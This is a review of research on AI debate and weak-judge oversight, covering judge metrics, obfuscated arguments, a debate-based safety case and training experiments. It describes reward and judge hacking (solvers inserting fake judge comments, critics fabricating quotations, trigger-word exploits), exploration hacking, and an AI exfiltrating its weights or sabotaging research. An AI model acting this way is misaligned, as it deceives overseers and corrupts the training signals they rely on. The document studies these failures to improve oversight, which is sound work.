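The Matthews correlation coefficient is 1 when every verdict is correct, −1 when every verdict is wrong, and 0 on average when the judge guesses. For a judge who always agrees, the formula gives 0 ÷ 0, which statisticians set to zero by convention. Kenton and colleagues (2026) used the coefficient to track their judge during training. They chose it because it uses all four counts, is less distorted than accuracy when one kind of answer is much more common, and can reveal errors in either direction. The last property matters in debate because a critic might learn to persuade the judge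 to reject correct answers.

The coefficient still depends somewhat on how often the model is right. If the judge who checks accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, but the model got only half its answers right, the coefficient would be 0.46 instead of 0.34, while Youden's J would stay at 0.45. Part of a fall in the coefficient during training could therefore come from the model's improvement rather than from a change in how well the judge handles right and wrong answers.

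### Agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the stronger model (the agent) picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer more than 90% of the time. With agents this truthful, OpenTrust would beat any real oversight protocol that used a weak judge, even though it involves no oversight.

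They propose measuring how much better an agent does by arguing for the truth. The experimenter runs the protocol twice on each question, once with the agent arguing for the true answer and once for the false one, and records how strongly the judge believes the agent each time:

agent score difference = log(probability the judge gives the true answer when the agent argues for it) − log(probability the judge gives the false answer when the agent argues for it)

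In their example, the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 when the agent argues for it, and gives the false answer a probability of 0.6 when the agent argues for that one. The score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29 with natural logarithms. The two probabilities add up to more than 1 because they come from separate conversations. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1, so the score is zero.

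In simultaneous debate between identical debaters, the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater counts as the agent. So if the judge gives the true answer a probability of p, it gives the false one 1 − p. The agent score difference is then log(p ÷ (1 − p)), which rises with p and is therefore equivalent to a judge score in this case.

The judge alone can also serve as a baseline. An agent rewarded for agreeing with the judge's existing opinion does best by arguing for whatever the judge already believes, much as if the developer had trained it on the judge's answers. Comparing a protocol with this baseline therefore compares two incentives to tell the truth, which makes sense even when the agent has information the judge lacks.

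Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also use the score to estimate which answer an agent would choose. The lower the "temperature" in their formula, the more consistently the agent picks the answer that earns more reward. With a score of 0.29, the agent would argue for the truth 57% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 95% of the time at a temperature of 0.1. A small advantage for truth may therefore be enough to make the agent usually argue for it, if training makes the agent sensitive to that advantage.

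### The calculator experiment

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues demonstrated the measure in a small experiment on 100 grade-school mathematics problems. The judge was GPT-4o mini without a calculator. The agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one.

The results use squared errors instead of logarithms, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. By the paper's formula, this version of the score equals twice the difference between the two probabilities, so it ranges from −2 to 2. "Single argument" in the table means that the judge read one agent's case and could not ask questions, which is the paper's simplified model of RLHF.

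| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| Single argument | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate scored highest, but it beat the judge alone by only 0.13 to 0.19. With 100 questions, the standard error of the judge-alone score could be as large as 0.16, so the lead may be due to chance. Consultancy did far too poorly for chance to explain its result. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that consultants manipulate the judge when answering its questions, since the single-argument protocol, which lacks such questions, did far better. But the consultants also had a different prompt, in which they were told that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct. The questions may therefore not explain the whole difference.

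The calculator probably mattered less than the design suggests, because it does little to expose conceptual mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the wrong answers, was told to prefer such mistakes because an agent with a calculator would be unlikely to add two numbers wrong. The averages also combine agents with and without the calculator, so they don't show its effect.

More persuasive agents gave truth a larger advantage in debate, but not in consultancy. This agrees with Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. With only five agents, the trend is suggestive at most.

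### Is judge accuracy really the wrong measure?

OpenTrust is a good argument against judging a protocol by overall accuracy when the agent picks its own side. It works less well against the earlier experiments with assigned roles, which already guard against credulity by making half the arguments wrong. If each answer gets an advocate equally often, the average probability that the judge gives the right answer is

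½ × (p_true + 1 − p_false) = ½ + ½ × (p_true − p_false)

where p_true and p_false are the probabilities in the definition of the agent score difference. The squared-error version of that score is 2 × (p_true − p_false), so it must rank protocols in the same order as this average. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues write that their measure is not equivalent to judge accuracy for consultancy, and with logarithms that's true. With the version they used in the experiment, the remaining difference is that accuracy counts only which side of 50% the judge ends up on. In their example of 0.8 and 0.6, the judge sides with the agent both times and is right half the time, yet the agent still earns more by telling the truth. Accuracy would miss that incentive.

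The choice between logarithms and squared errors can matter just as much. For example, a more suspicious judge might believe a truthful agent with probability 0.3 and a liar with probability 0.1. Its squared-error score is 0.4, the same as for the judge with 0.8 and 0.6, but its logarithmic score is 1.10, almost four times the other judge's 0.29. It makes sense to use the version that matches the training reward. Kenton and colleagues (2026) reward the solver with its share of the judge's votes, so the plain difference in probabilities suits their method better.

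Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues raise a stronger objection to open roles, which is that the results depend heavily on what current models argue for, and a future model might argue differently. If the model is honest but sometimes mistaken, the judge never faces deliberate lies. Assigned roles do include lies, but on questions where the lie may be unusually easy to spot. An experimenter worried about both honest mistakes and deception therefore needs both kinds of test, and should report acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately in each. Readers can then calculate accuracy, macro-F1, Youden's J and the Matthews coefficient if they also know how often the model was right.

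An average can also hide rare failures. A protocol might reward an agent for telling the truth on 95 questions out of 100 and for lying on the other five. The average would look excellent, but a model that could recognize those five questions would have a reason to lie on them. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues give the example of a single piece of vulnerable code that lets an AI copy its weights out of a developer's control. They suggest looking at a protocol's worst scores as well as its average.

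### Models that lie on request

The agent score difference depends on models lying convincingly when an experimenter tells them to. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge this and note that earlier debate experiments have the same weakness. If the agent lies badly, the judge will disbelieve it for reasons unrelated to the protocol. Suppose a skilled liar would convince the judge with probability 0.6, but the model in the experiment does so with probability only 0.3. If the truthful agent's probability is 0.8 in both cases, the score is 0.98 instead of 0.29, and the protocol looks much safer than it is.

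There is good reason to expect debaters and consultants to lie badly when they defend wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues (2024) point out that developers had trained all the models they used in these roles to be honest, among other things, which may have made them worse at defending wrong answers. They suggest repeating the experiment with models trained only to be helpful. Such models might lie more willingly, but they would still be following an instruction to lie, and would not have learned from experience which lies work on a particular judge.

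## Why might accuracy before training fail to predict training?

Most debate experiments measure a judge's accuracy on arguments written by prompted models. Training changes those arguments, because a debater rewarded for winning will drop the ones that don't persuade its judge and repeat the ones that do. The judge's accuracy could then rise if the debaters get better at exposing each other's errors, or fall if they get better at hiding their own.

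### What debate theory guarantees

The theory describes the end of training, when play has settled into a Nash equilibrium, where neither debater can raise its expected reward by changing only its own strategy. As Kenton and colleagues (2024) summarize the 2018 proposal, the hope is that in every equilibrium both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. If the opponent has a reply that exposes a lie to the judge, the liar loses and would do better by telling the truth, so the lie can't be part of an equilibrium.

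Prompted debaters may be far from playing optimally. An honest debater might overlook a winning reply, which makes the protocol look worse than it is, while a dishonest one might not try a lie the judge would have believed, which makes it look better. Kenton and colleagues accept that their experiment therefore gives little evidence about debate as a training method.

Debaters may also have trouble reaching an equilibrium. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier theory mostly analyzes the game for a known judge and leaves out how the debaters learn what the judge accepts. In the paper's model, the debaters see only verdicts, never the correct answers. In one example, a responder that lets false claims pass is still optimal under the usual win-or-lose objective, because a perfect proposer would beat it in every round anyway.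 With that responder, the proposer is wrong in at least a quarter of rounds on average, however long training lasts. If the responder is scored only on rounds it could have won, the expected total number of mistakes is at most 1.5.

Lechner and colleagues also prove that a few wrong verdicts can cause many wrong answers. If the best possible learner would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to k × d, even if the debaters cooperate. This is a worst case constructed for a proof, but it means a judge who is wrong in 1% of rounds could leave the model wrong far more often.

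### Arguments that nobody can refute

The case for honest equilibria assumes that a debater can show where an opponent's false argument fails. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) call an argument obfuscated if it contains a flaw that neither debater could find with any feasible amount of computation.

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a 600-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. One argues that it is prime by splitting the possible divisors into a thousand ranges and claiming that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can tell that the argument is wrong, because fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. But neither can tell which claim is false, and an opponent who challenges ranges at random will nearly always challenge a true one. A judge who knew the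 fast test could settle this question, but most questions have no such test.

In the usual form of debate, a debater loses if it can't point to the flaw in its opponent's argument, so a dishonest debater can force at least a draw with an obfuscated argument. Training debaters to win gives them a reason to write such arguments, which debaters that are only prompted don't particularly have. A judge's accuracy before training is therefore probably a poor predictor of how well it would judge these arguments.

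Buhl and colleagues base their plan on a newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, which aims to make obfuscation a losing strategy. A prover breaks its argument into subclaims, and an estimator gives each one a probability, which lets the estimator express doubt without naming the exact error. The protocol works only if small changes in those probabilities don't change the final answer. Otherwise, it returns no answer, which is safe but not useful. A prover might also get away with using one word in different senses in different subclaims.

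### What a safety case needs

A safety case sets out a developer's reasons and evidence for believing that a system won't cause unacceptable harm where it is used. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. A developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, and it is the best one available to them and not just a place where learning stalled.
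2. Near that equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The share stays small after deployment.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

Accurate verdicts support only part of the second claim. The first claim also requires evidence that the models aren't holding back. A model might engage in exploration hacking, where it avoids a strategy that would earn high reward so that training never reinforces it. One proposed check is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't avoiding better strategies. Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to rule out exploration hacking reliably.

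For the third claim, they would keep training the agent on debates about its real work. For the fourth, they would run it in an offline datacenter that developers regularly reset, so that occasional errors can't add up to a disaster. They don't think anyone can make a strong case of this kind today.

The sketch also relies on the judges' verdicts. Judge accuracy counts random and systematic errors equally, but Buhl and colleagues worry only about systematic ones, such as those caused by human biases, because they expect random errors to "wash out" over training.

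### Two judges with the same accuracy

Suppose a model answers 1,000 problems and gets half of them right. Two judges each give the correct verdict on 750 of the answers. One judge is noisy and makes its errors at random. The other is exploitable, accepting every right answer but also 250 wrong ones that share a feature, such as a confident appeal to a famous theorem.

| | Noisy judge | Exploitable judge |
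|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 375 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| Wrong answers accepted, before training | 125 of 500 | 250 of 500 |
| Accuracy, before training | 75% | 75% |
| Youden's J, before training | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong answers accepted, after training | 125 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| Accuracy, after training | 75% | 50% |
| Youden's J, after training | 0.5 | 0 |

To see how training produces the lower half of the table, suppose the model can't solve the 500 problems it got wrong. The noisy judge accepts a quarter of its wrong answers whatever they look like, so training has nothing consistent to reinforce. The exploitable judge always accepts a wrong answer that cites the theorem and never accepts one that doesn't, so training makes the citation more common. If f is the share of wrong answers with the feature, the exploitable judge's accuracy is

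accuracy = 1 − f ÷ 2

The judge's accuracy starts at 75% with f = 0.5, falls to 60% when f reaches 0.8, and ends at 50% when every wrong answer cites the theorem. Accuracy would fall less if the model learned to solve more problems, because a judge who accepts every answer is right as often as the model is. But once right and wrong answers earn the same reward, training no longer favors right answers. The developer could not have predicted the drop from any score computed from the verdicts before training, including Youden's J, without looking at what the errors had in common.

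*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found the same pattern in real training runs. Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained two small models on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and deliberately added errors to an automatic answer check. Random errors mostly just slowed learning. Rejecting correct answers written in a certain way had the same effect, because the models learned to write differently. When the check rejected everything in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese.

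Wrongly accepting answers did more harm. When the check accepted near misses, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to almost 100% within about 50 training steps, and the models stopped improving. Learning also stalled early when the check accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". When the word was "python", one model learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number as the code's supposed output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives final accuracies of 85.6% with a clean check, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

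The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues changed the check to accept near misses on only one side of the correct answer, instead of both. The changed check made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results. For errors triggered by a word or phrase, the outcome depended mainly on how often the model already used the phrase and whether answers containing it tended to be right. Both can be measured before training, but only by someone who already suspects that the phrase triggers errors.

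These were planted errors on one simple task, and a real judge's errors would be messier. However, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) also found that accuracy before training was a poor guide, since simulated judges with random errors did at least as well in training as real judges that were equally or more accurate. Judges can also get worse because the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that correctly rejected 68% of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger one's.

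Random errors also don't always average out during training. Gupta and Joshi report that one model reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Another model collapsed when only 30% were flipped. A noisy judge is safer than an exploitable one, but researchers have to test how much noise a given model can tolerate.

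### Accurate rewards can teach slowly

Even a judge that makes no errors can be a poor teacher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed this for the reward models used in RLHF in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy as the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly, which doesn't capture how far apart the scores are.

Accuracy doesn't measure how much higher a reward model scores right answers than wrong ones, and that gap affects how fast training moves toward right answers. Suppose one reward model gives right answers 0.51 and wrong ones 0.49. It ranks every pair correctly, but right answers score only 0.02 higher. Another gives the right answer 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1 on 80% of questions, and does the reverse on the rest. It is only 80% accurate, but right answers score 0.48 higher on average, so training moves toward them faster.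 Rescaling the scores can't always fix this, because a reward model might give widely different scores only to answers that the model being trained almost never writes.

Razin and colleagues measure this separation by reward variance, the variance of the scores across the answers the model is likely to give. They prove that

minimum training time for a given improvement ∝ (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

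If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer.

To test this, the researchers treated one reward model's scores as the truth and trained a language model with several imperfect substitutes, which ranked 59% to 66% of the language model's own answers correctly. They also tried a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave the answers nearly equal scores. Training with it improved the true score more slowly than training with less accurate reward models. After one pass through the data, the gain in true score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. These correlations are rough because there were so few reward models, and the negative one is partly due to including a perfectly accurate model that was designed to work poorly for training.

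Accuracy mattered more as training continued. The gains from the imperfect reward models eventually leveled off, and the true score could start to fall as the language model exploited their errors. The best reward model also differed between language models, so a judge that works well for training one model may work poorly for its successor.

Other work on reward models suggests that the reasons behind a verdict matter. *R-Align* (2026) examines reward models that write a rationale before choosing between two answers. On one benchmark, it reports a correlation of only 0.37 between the accuracy of these choices and the performance of models trained with the reward models. The correlation rose to 0.95 when the score also checked whether the rationale was sound. All the reward models were between 73% and 76% accurate, and such a narrow range would weaken almost any correlation. Still, the result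 is a good reason to check a debate judge's reasoning as well as its verdicts, because a judge who is right for the wrong reason may be easy to exploit later. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), for example, models trained on small judges' scores earned more and more reward, while a stronger judge's scores for them eventually fell.

### Do more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate?

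Training debaters takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for less demanding ways to imitate its pressure on them. One way is to compare debaters who differ in persuasiveness. If judges are more accurate with debaters who win more often, then training debaters to win might also improve accuracy.

Khan and colleagues held a tournament on the hidden-story questions among 20 debaters, which they made from four language models by varying how they selected or revised each debater's arguments. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N arguments, and another model picks the one most likely to persuade the judge. Each debater played four matches and received an Elo rating based on its wins, which can be calculated without knowing the right answers. They then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on new questions.

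Khan and colleagues found that judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. Higher-rated debaters were better at defending both answers, especially the right one. But in consultancy, more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending right answers, so selection mostly improved their defense of wrong ones.

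The debate result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that a given model becomes more truthful as it learns to win. The underlying language model had the largest effect on a debater's rating, and GPT-4-Turbo ranked highest, so the trend partly shows that better models have better debates. The task also let debaters support their claims with verified quotations, which probably favors the truth.

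The trend was weaker when Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested it on more tasks. They compared Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with best-of-4 selection as debaters, each writing only an opening argument. On questions about a text hidden from the judge, the judge was somewhat more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. On questions without a hidden text, ratings and accuracy both varied little. Every debater did better when defending the right answer, but on these questions that advantage didn't clearly grow with the debater's rating. Five debaters, two of them the same model, are also too few to establish a trend.

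Of the five debaters, the best-of-4 debater is the closest to a trained one, because it is the same model with its arguments selected for persuasiveness. Selection raised its rating but didn't significantly raise the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method. The test is weak, though, because four samples give little choice, and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the most persuasive argument without using the judge's own scores.

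### Measuring the proposer instead of the judge

A developer who trains a model on debate mainly wants it to give right answers. In 2026, a team at the research group Arcadia Alignment therefore used best-of-N to measure the accuracy of the proposer's selected answers instead of the judge's accuracy.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, acted as judge and gave a probability that each solution was correct. The team then calculated how often best-of-n would select each solution. If a solution has rank r among N, with N the judge's favorite, the probability is

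(r ÷ N)^n − ((r − 1) ÷ N)^n

With 50 solutions, best-of-1 has a 2% chance of selecting the judge's favorite, and best-of-20 has a 33% chance. Raising n therefore simulates a proposer that has learned more about what the judge prefers.

On ten programming problems, the team raised the proposer's selection from best-of-1 to best-of-20. Without a critic, the selected solutions convinced the judge more often but were correct less often. When the judge also read a critique, accuracy rose with selection instead. Letting the proposer answer the critique raised accuracy further. Letting the proposer think for longer, to match the length of the debate, did not help as much.

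Results varied across the other tasks. On visual logic puzzles, selection improved accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic. On formal mathematics proofs, a critic helped, but letting the proposer respond lowered accuracy, and extra thinking worked better than debate. Selecting the most damaging critique instead of using an ordinary one made no significant difference on any of the three tasks. This fits poorly with the theory, which relies on both sides improving, but the samples were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

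One of the programming problems shows why it helps to check the critic's reasoning. The task was to calculate the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a star with N arms of length M. The proposer had guessed a formula that fit the only example it checked. In a weak critique, the critic tested the formula on two arms of length one, calculated that the answer was 6, and found that the formula agreed. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of winning. In a stronger critique, the critic calculated 4 for the same case and declared the formula wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The correct answer is 5, because the walk reaches one end in one step and then needs four more on average to reach the other, so the judge was right to reject the formula but was convinced by a wrong calculation.

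The study covers 28 problems, ten of them in programming. Drawing thousands of critiques per problem makes each result more precise, but it doesn't make ten problems representative. The main analysis used problems that Sonnet 4.6 solved less than 60% of the time, though 30 randomly chosen problems of intermediate difficulty showed similar trends. The debaters could not reason privately, and the judge answered with a single word. When the judge was allowed to reason on the programming problems, accuracy rose mainly in the version without a critic.

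The team considers success under best-of-N necessary but not sufficient for a protocol to work in reinforcement learning. It may not even be necessary, since training could teach critics to find flaws that no amount of sampling from the original model would reveal. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward models, found that their accuracy strongly predicts how well best-of-N works, while RLHF results also depend on whether the reward model and the trained model share a lineage. Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, which uses only the ranking. A best-of-N test would therefore miss the problem of scores that are correctly ordered but too close together.

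Best-of-N can also miss rare tricks. If a model uses a misleading argument in 1% of its outputs, the argument has a 4% chance of appearing among four samples and an 18% chance among 20. Best-of-N doesn't update the model, so the rate is still 1% on the next problem, whereas reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to use the argument again after it succeeds.

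## What happened when models were trained against weak judges?

Researchers first trained debaters on QuALITY, with the story hidden from the judge. Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an experiment in which the debaters and the judge started as versions of Claude 2. Each debater wrote one argument for its assigned answer without seeing its opponent's, and training rewarded whichever argument the judge found more convincing. The judge trained alongside them on the correct answers. Its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. Stronger debaters didn't clearly make the judge more accurate, so most of the gain probably came from training the judge.

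In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) kept the judge fixed while they trained the debaters. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and the judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers had tuned on human verdicts. They generated two versions of each speech, estimated how confident each would leave the judge, and trained the model towards the more convincing one. The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The same kind of training made consultants more persuasive but did not improve the judge's accuracy.

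The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had before training. Refuting the opponent seems to have mattered little, since judges were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after reading two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments. The judge was a much more capable model than the debaters and lacked only the story, so the experiment doesn't show how a less capable judge would do. In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the researchers said they had made the supervisor more accurate, while the aim is to make the trained model more accurate. Debaters with assigned answers can't become more accurate, because they don't choose which answer to defend.

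### A solver, a critic and a frozen judge

Kenton and colleagues (2026) let the model choose its own answer and measured how often it was right. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which never changed during training. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult high-school contest. The researchers used half of the problems for training and half for validation, and compared four methods:

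| Method | What the judge reads | Solver's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF baseline | Solution | r | No critic |
| Debate | Solution and critique | r | 1 − r |
| Debate with rebuttal | Solution, critique and rebuttal | r for both turns | 1 − r |
| RLVR | No judge | 1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0 | No critic |

Here r is the share of the judge's eight votes that go to the solver, before any penalties for bad formatting or excess length.

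One model plays both solver and critic, with a different prompt for each role, and reasons privately before every turn. For each problem, the training program picks a turn at random. It generates the earlier turns once, samples several versions of the chosen turn, and plays each version through to a verdict. The rewards then update the model for that turn only. In debate without a rebuttal, about half of the training therefore goes to writing solutions and half to criticizing them.

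After training, a developer would keep only the solver's first turn. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to an attorney who argues one side regardless of the truth. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as the solutions improve.

### Where the 45% comes from

Validation accuracy peaked at 72.63% with the RLAIF baseline, 74.74% with debate and 77.30% with RLVR. The share of the gap that debate recovered is therefore

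(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 ≈ 45%

All three figures are the policy's accuracy, not the judge's.

The ratio is uncertain because Kenton and colleagues had only one RLVR run to set the ceiling, while they pooled three baseline runs and four debate runs. The lower limit of their 95% interval for RLVR is 75.85%. If that were the ceiling, debate would have recovered about 66% of the gap. They calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than the baseline's, but warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

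### Why a steady judge matters more than two points

Comparing peak accuracies favors the baseline, because its accuracy peaked early and then fell, while debate's stayed near its peak. Without the correct answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and sees only the reward, which in the baseline kept rising as accuracy fell.

The comparison between debate and the baseline depends heavily on when training stops. If the baseline had dropped to a hypothetical 68% by then, while debate was still at 74.7% and RLVR at 77.3%, debate would be 6.7 points ahead of the baseline and would recover 72% of the gap between the baseline and RLVR. Kenton and colleagues consider this lasting accuracy more important in practice than the two-point difference between the peaks.

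Debate stayed accurate for longer than the baseline because its judge did. The Matthews coefficient, which measures how closely the judge's verdicts track the truth, declined steadily in the baseline but remained stable for much longer in debate.

The baseline solver learned to write comments into its solutions as if they came from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its outputs contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the judge began to repeat the solver's steps instead of examining them. An accuracy test run before training on ordinary solutions would have included few if any of these comments, so it couldn't have measured how well the judge resists them. Solvers that trained with a critic didn't develop this habit, though they still took shortcuts and occasionally declared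 a problem flawed.

However, debate also trained the solver more slowly. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's to keep the two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained solutions. Some of the delay in judge hacking may reflect less training per step, which a baseline run at the lower learning rate would help test. Slower training probably doesn't explain all of the delay, because the debaters seem to have finished learning well before the end of the run. When the researchers matched solvers against critics from slightly different points in training, the solver stopped clearly improving after about 40% of the run and the critic after about 25%. Accuracy also leveled off about 40% of the way through the run and then held steady.

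The experiment also suggests that tricks for persuading a judge generalize easily across problems. Rewards on training and validation problems stayed closer together with a model judge than with RLVR, and the difference was larger when the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems. They suggest this is because a judge may make the same exploitable error on every problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. If so, even a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could teach the policy a trick that works on all of them. Those few problems would have little effect on the judge's average accuracy before training.

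### A weaker judge and an extra turn

Kenton and colleagues repeated the comparison with the judge they had weakened by turning off its reasoning. The baseline hacked this judge very quickly. Debate did better, and debate with a rebuttal did best, on both the judge's Matthews coefficient and the policy's accuracy. Adding a rebuttal had shown no advantage in preliminary runs with the normal judge, presumably because that judge already performed well enough without one.

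With a rebuttal, the policy trained against the weakened judge became nearly as accurate as the one trained through ordinary debate with the normal judge. The two judges' accuracy also declined at about the same rate, though the weakened judge started lower. Kenton and colleagues conclude that how fast the judge's accuracy declines may matter more for keeping the policy accurate than where it starts, although lower judge accuracy does slow learning.

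This makes sense in terms of rewards. A poor judge that always accepts 60% of right solutions and 50% of wrong ones still gives right solutions 0.1 more reward on average throughout training. A much better judge might start by accepting 90% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones, but its rewards stop being useful once the policy has learned to get every wrong solution accepted. However, the conclusion about rates is based on comparing a few curves, and a judge with low enough initial accuracy would presumably provide no useful training signal.

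The transcripts were less encouraging than the accuracy figures. The critic mostly bluffed against the weakened judge. It made up quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and stressed its points in bold and capitals. When solvers had a rebuttal, they accused the critic in the same style. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when there was a rebuttal than when there wasn't.

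### Training overrides the prompt

The normal instructions told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm any correct solution. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, because conceding gave it no reward. A second prompt, which asked for the strongest evidence against the solution, led to the same behavior.

Kenton and colleagues also told some solvers to give wrong answers. These solvers began with much lower accuracy than solvers with the usual prompt, and one revealed the instruction by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". After training, both groups reached about the same peak accuracy. The researchers call this a relatively mild test, since an instruction to mislead is probably easier to override than a learned tendency to mislead.

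Experiments with prompted models depend heavily on instructions to be honest or to lie. If training erases the effect of these instructions, a judge's accuracy on debates between prompted models may be a poor predictor of its accuracy on debates between trained ones.

### When the critic hacks the judge

The critic can also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, critiques became much longer, the judge favored the longer text, and the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report in their post that accuracy collapsed. If the critic wins whatever the solver writes, right and wrong solutions both get close to no reward, so the solver has little to learn from.

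They solved this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalizing any excess. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, but the solver's accuracy remained stable. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error to a weak judge.

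The judge may limit how much an honest critic can achieve. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic, using the correct answers. When rewarded for classifying solutions correctly, the critic learned to do so reasonably well. When rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change.

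Training the critic alongside the solver seems to matter. Preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline. *RLAC* (Wu et al., 2026) also found that trained critics were more effective than fixed ones for training models to write factual text and code. Arcadia Alignment saw no clear benefit from stronger critiques in its best-of-N tests, but the critic in those tests was not trained.

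Changing the debate protocol may not prevent exploitation either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models in prover-estimator debate, the protocol on which Buhl and colleagues base their safety case. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information, even though the protocol in theory gives them an incentive to be honest.

The choice of task also limits what the Gemini experiment can show. A flawed argument can still reach the right answer, so a judge who accepts a critic's objection may have to solve the problem itself before ruling on the final answer, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to recognize on tasks without a single correct answer than in mathematics.

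### A policy that improved while its judge got worse

The concurrent study by Wells and colleagues had a less clear-cut result. They trained copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B to debate the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. One version of the debate ended with the critique, and a longer version added a rebuttal and a final reply from the critic. The policy became more accurate with both, and its final accuracy was between that of a solution-only baseline and that of RLVR.

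In the longer debates, however, the judge's accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mostly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. It often agreed with the solution at first and then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

The policy could keep improving because training depends on differences in reward. Suppose 80% of solutions are right and, after the critic's attacks, the judge accepts 20% of the right ones and 2% of the wrong ones. The judge's accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.98, or about 36%, which is worse than chance. But a right solution is still ten times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one. The training algorithm also compared each solution with other attempts at the same problem, so an attack that lowered all their rewards equally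 would not have affected training.

A fall in judge accuracy during training therefore doesn't always mean that the policy is getting worse. But this can't continue indefinitely, as the collapse in the unrestricted Gemini runs shows, because the difference in reward disappears once the judge rejects everything.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results mainly to the MATH problems, which Qwen had largely saturated before training. Critique length is another likely reason, since Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens per turn, several times the longest critique in the main Gemini runs. Their judge may also have been weaker relative to the debaters. Letting the critic speak last can't be the full explanation, because the critic also spoke last in the standard Gemini debates. No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time, and Wells and colleagues' published curves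 come from a single random seed.

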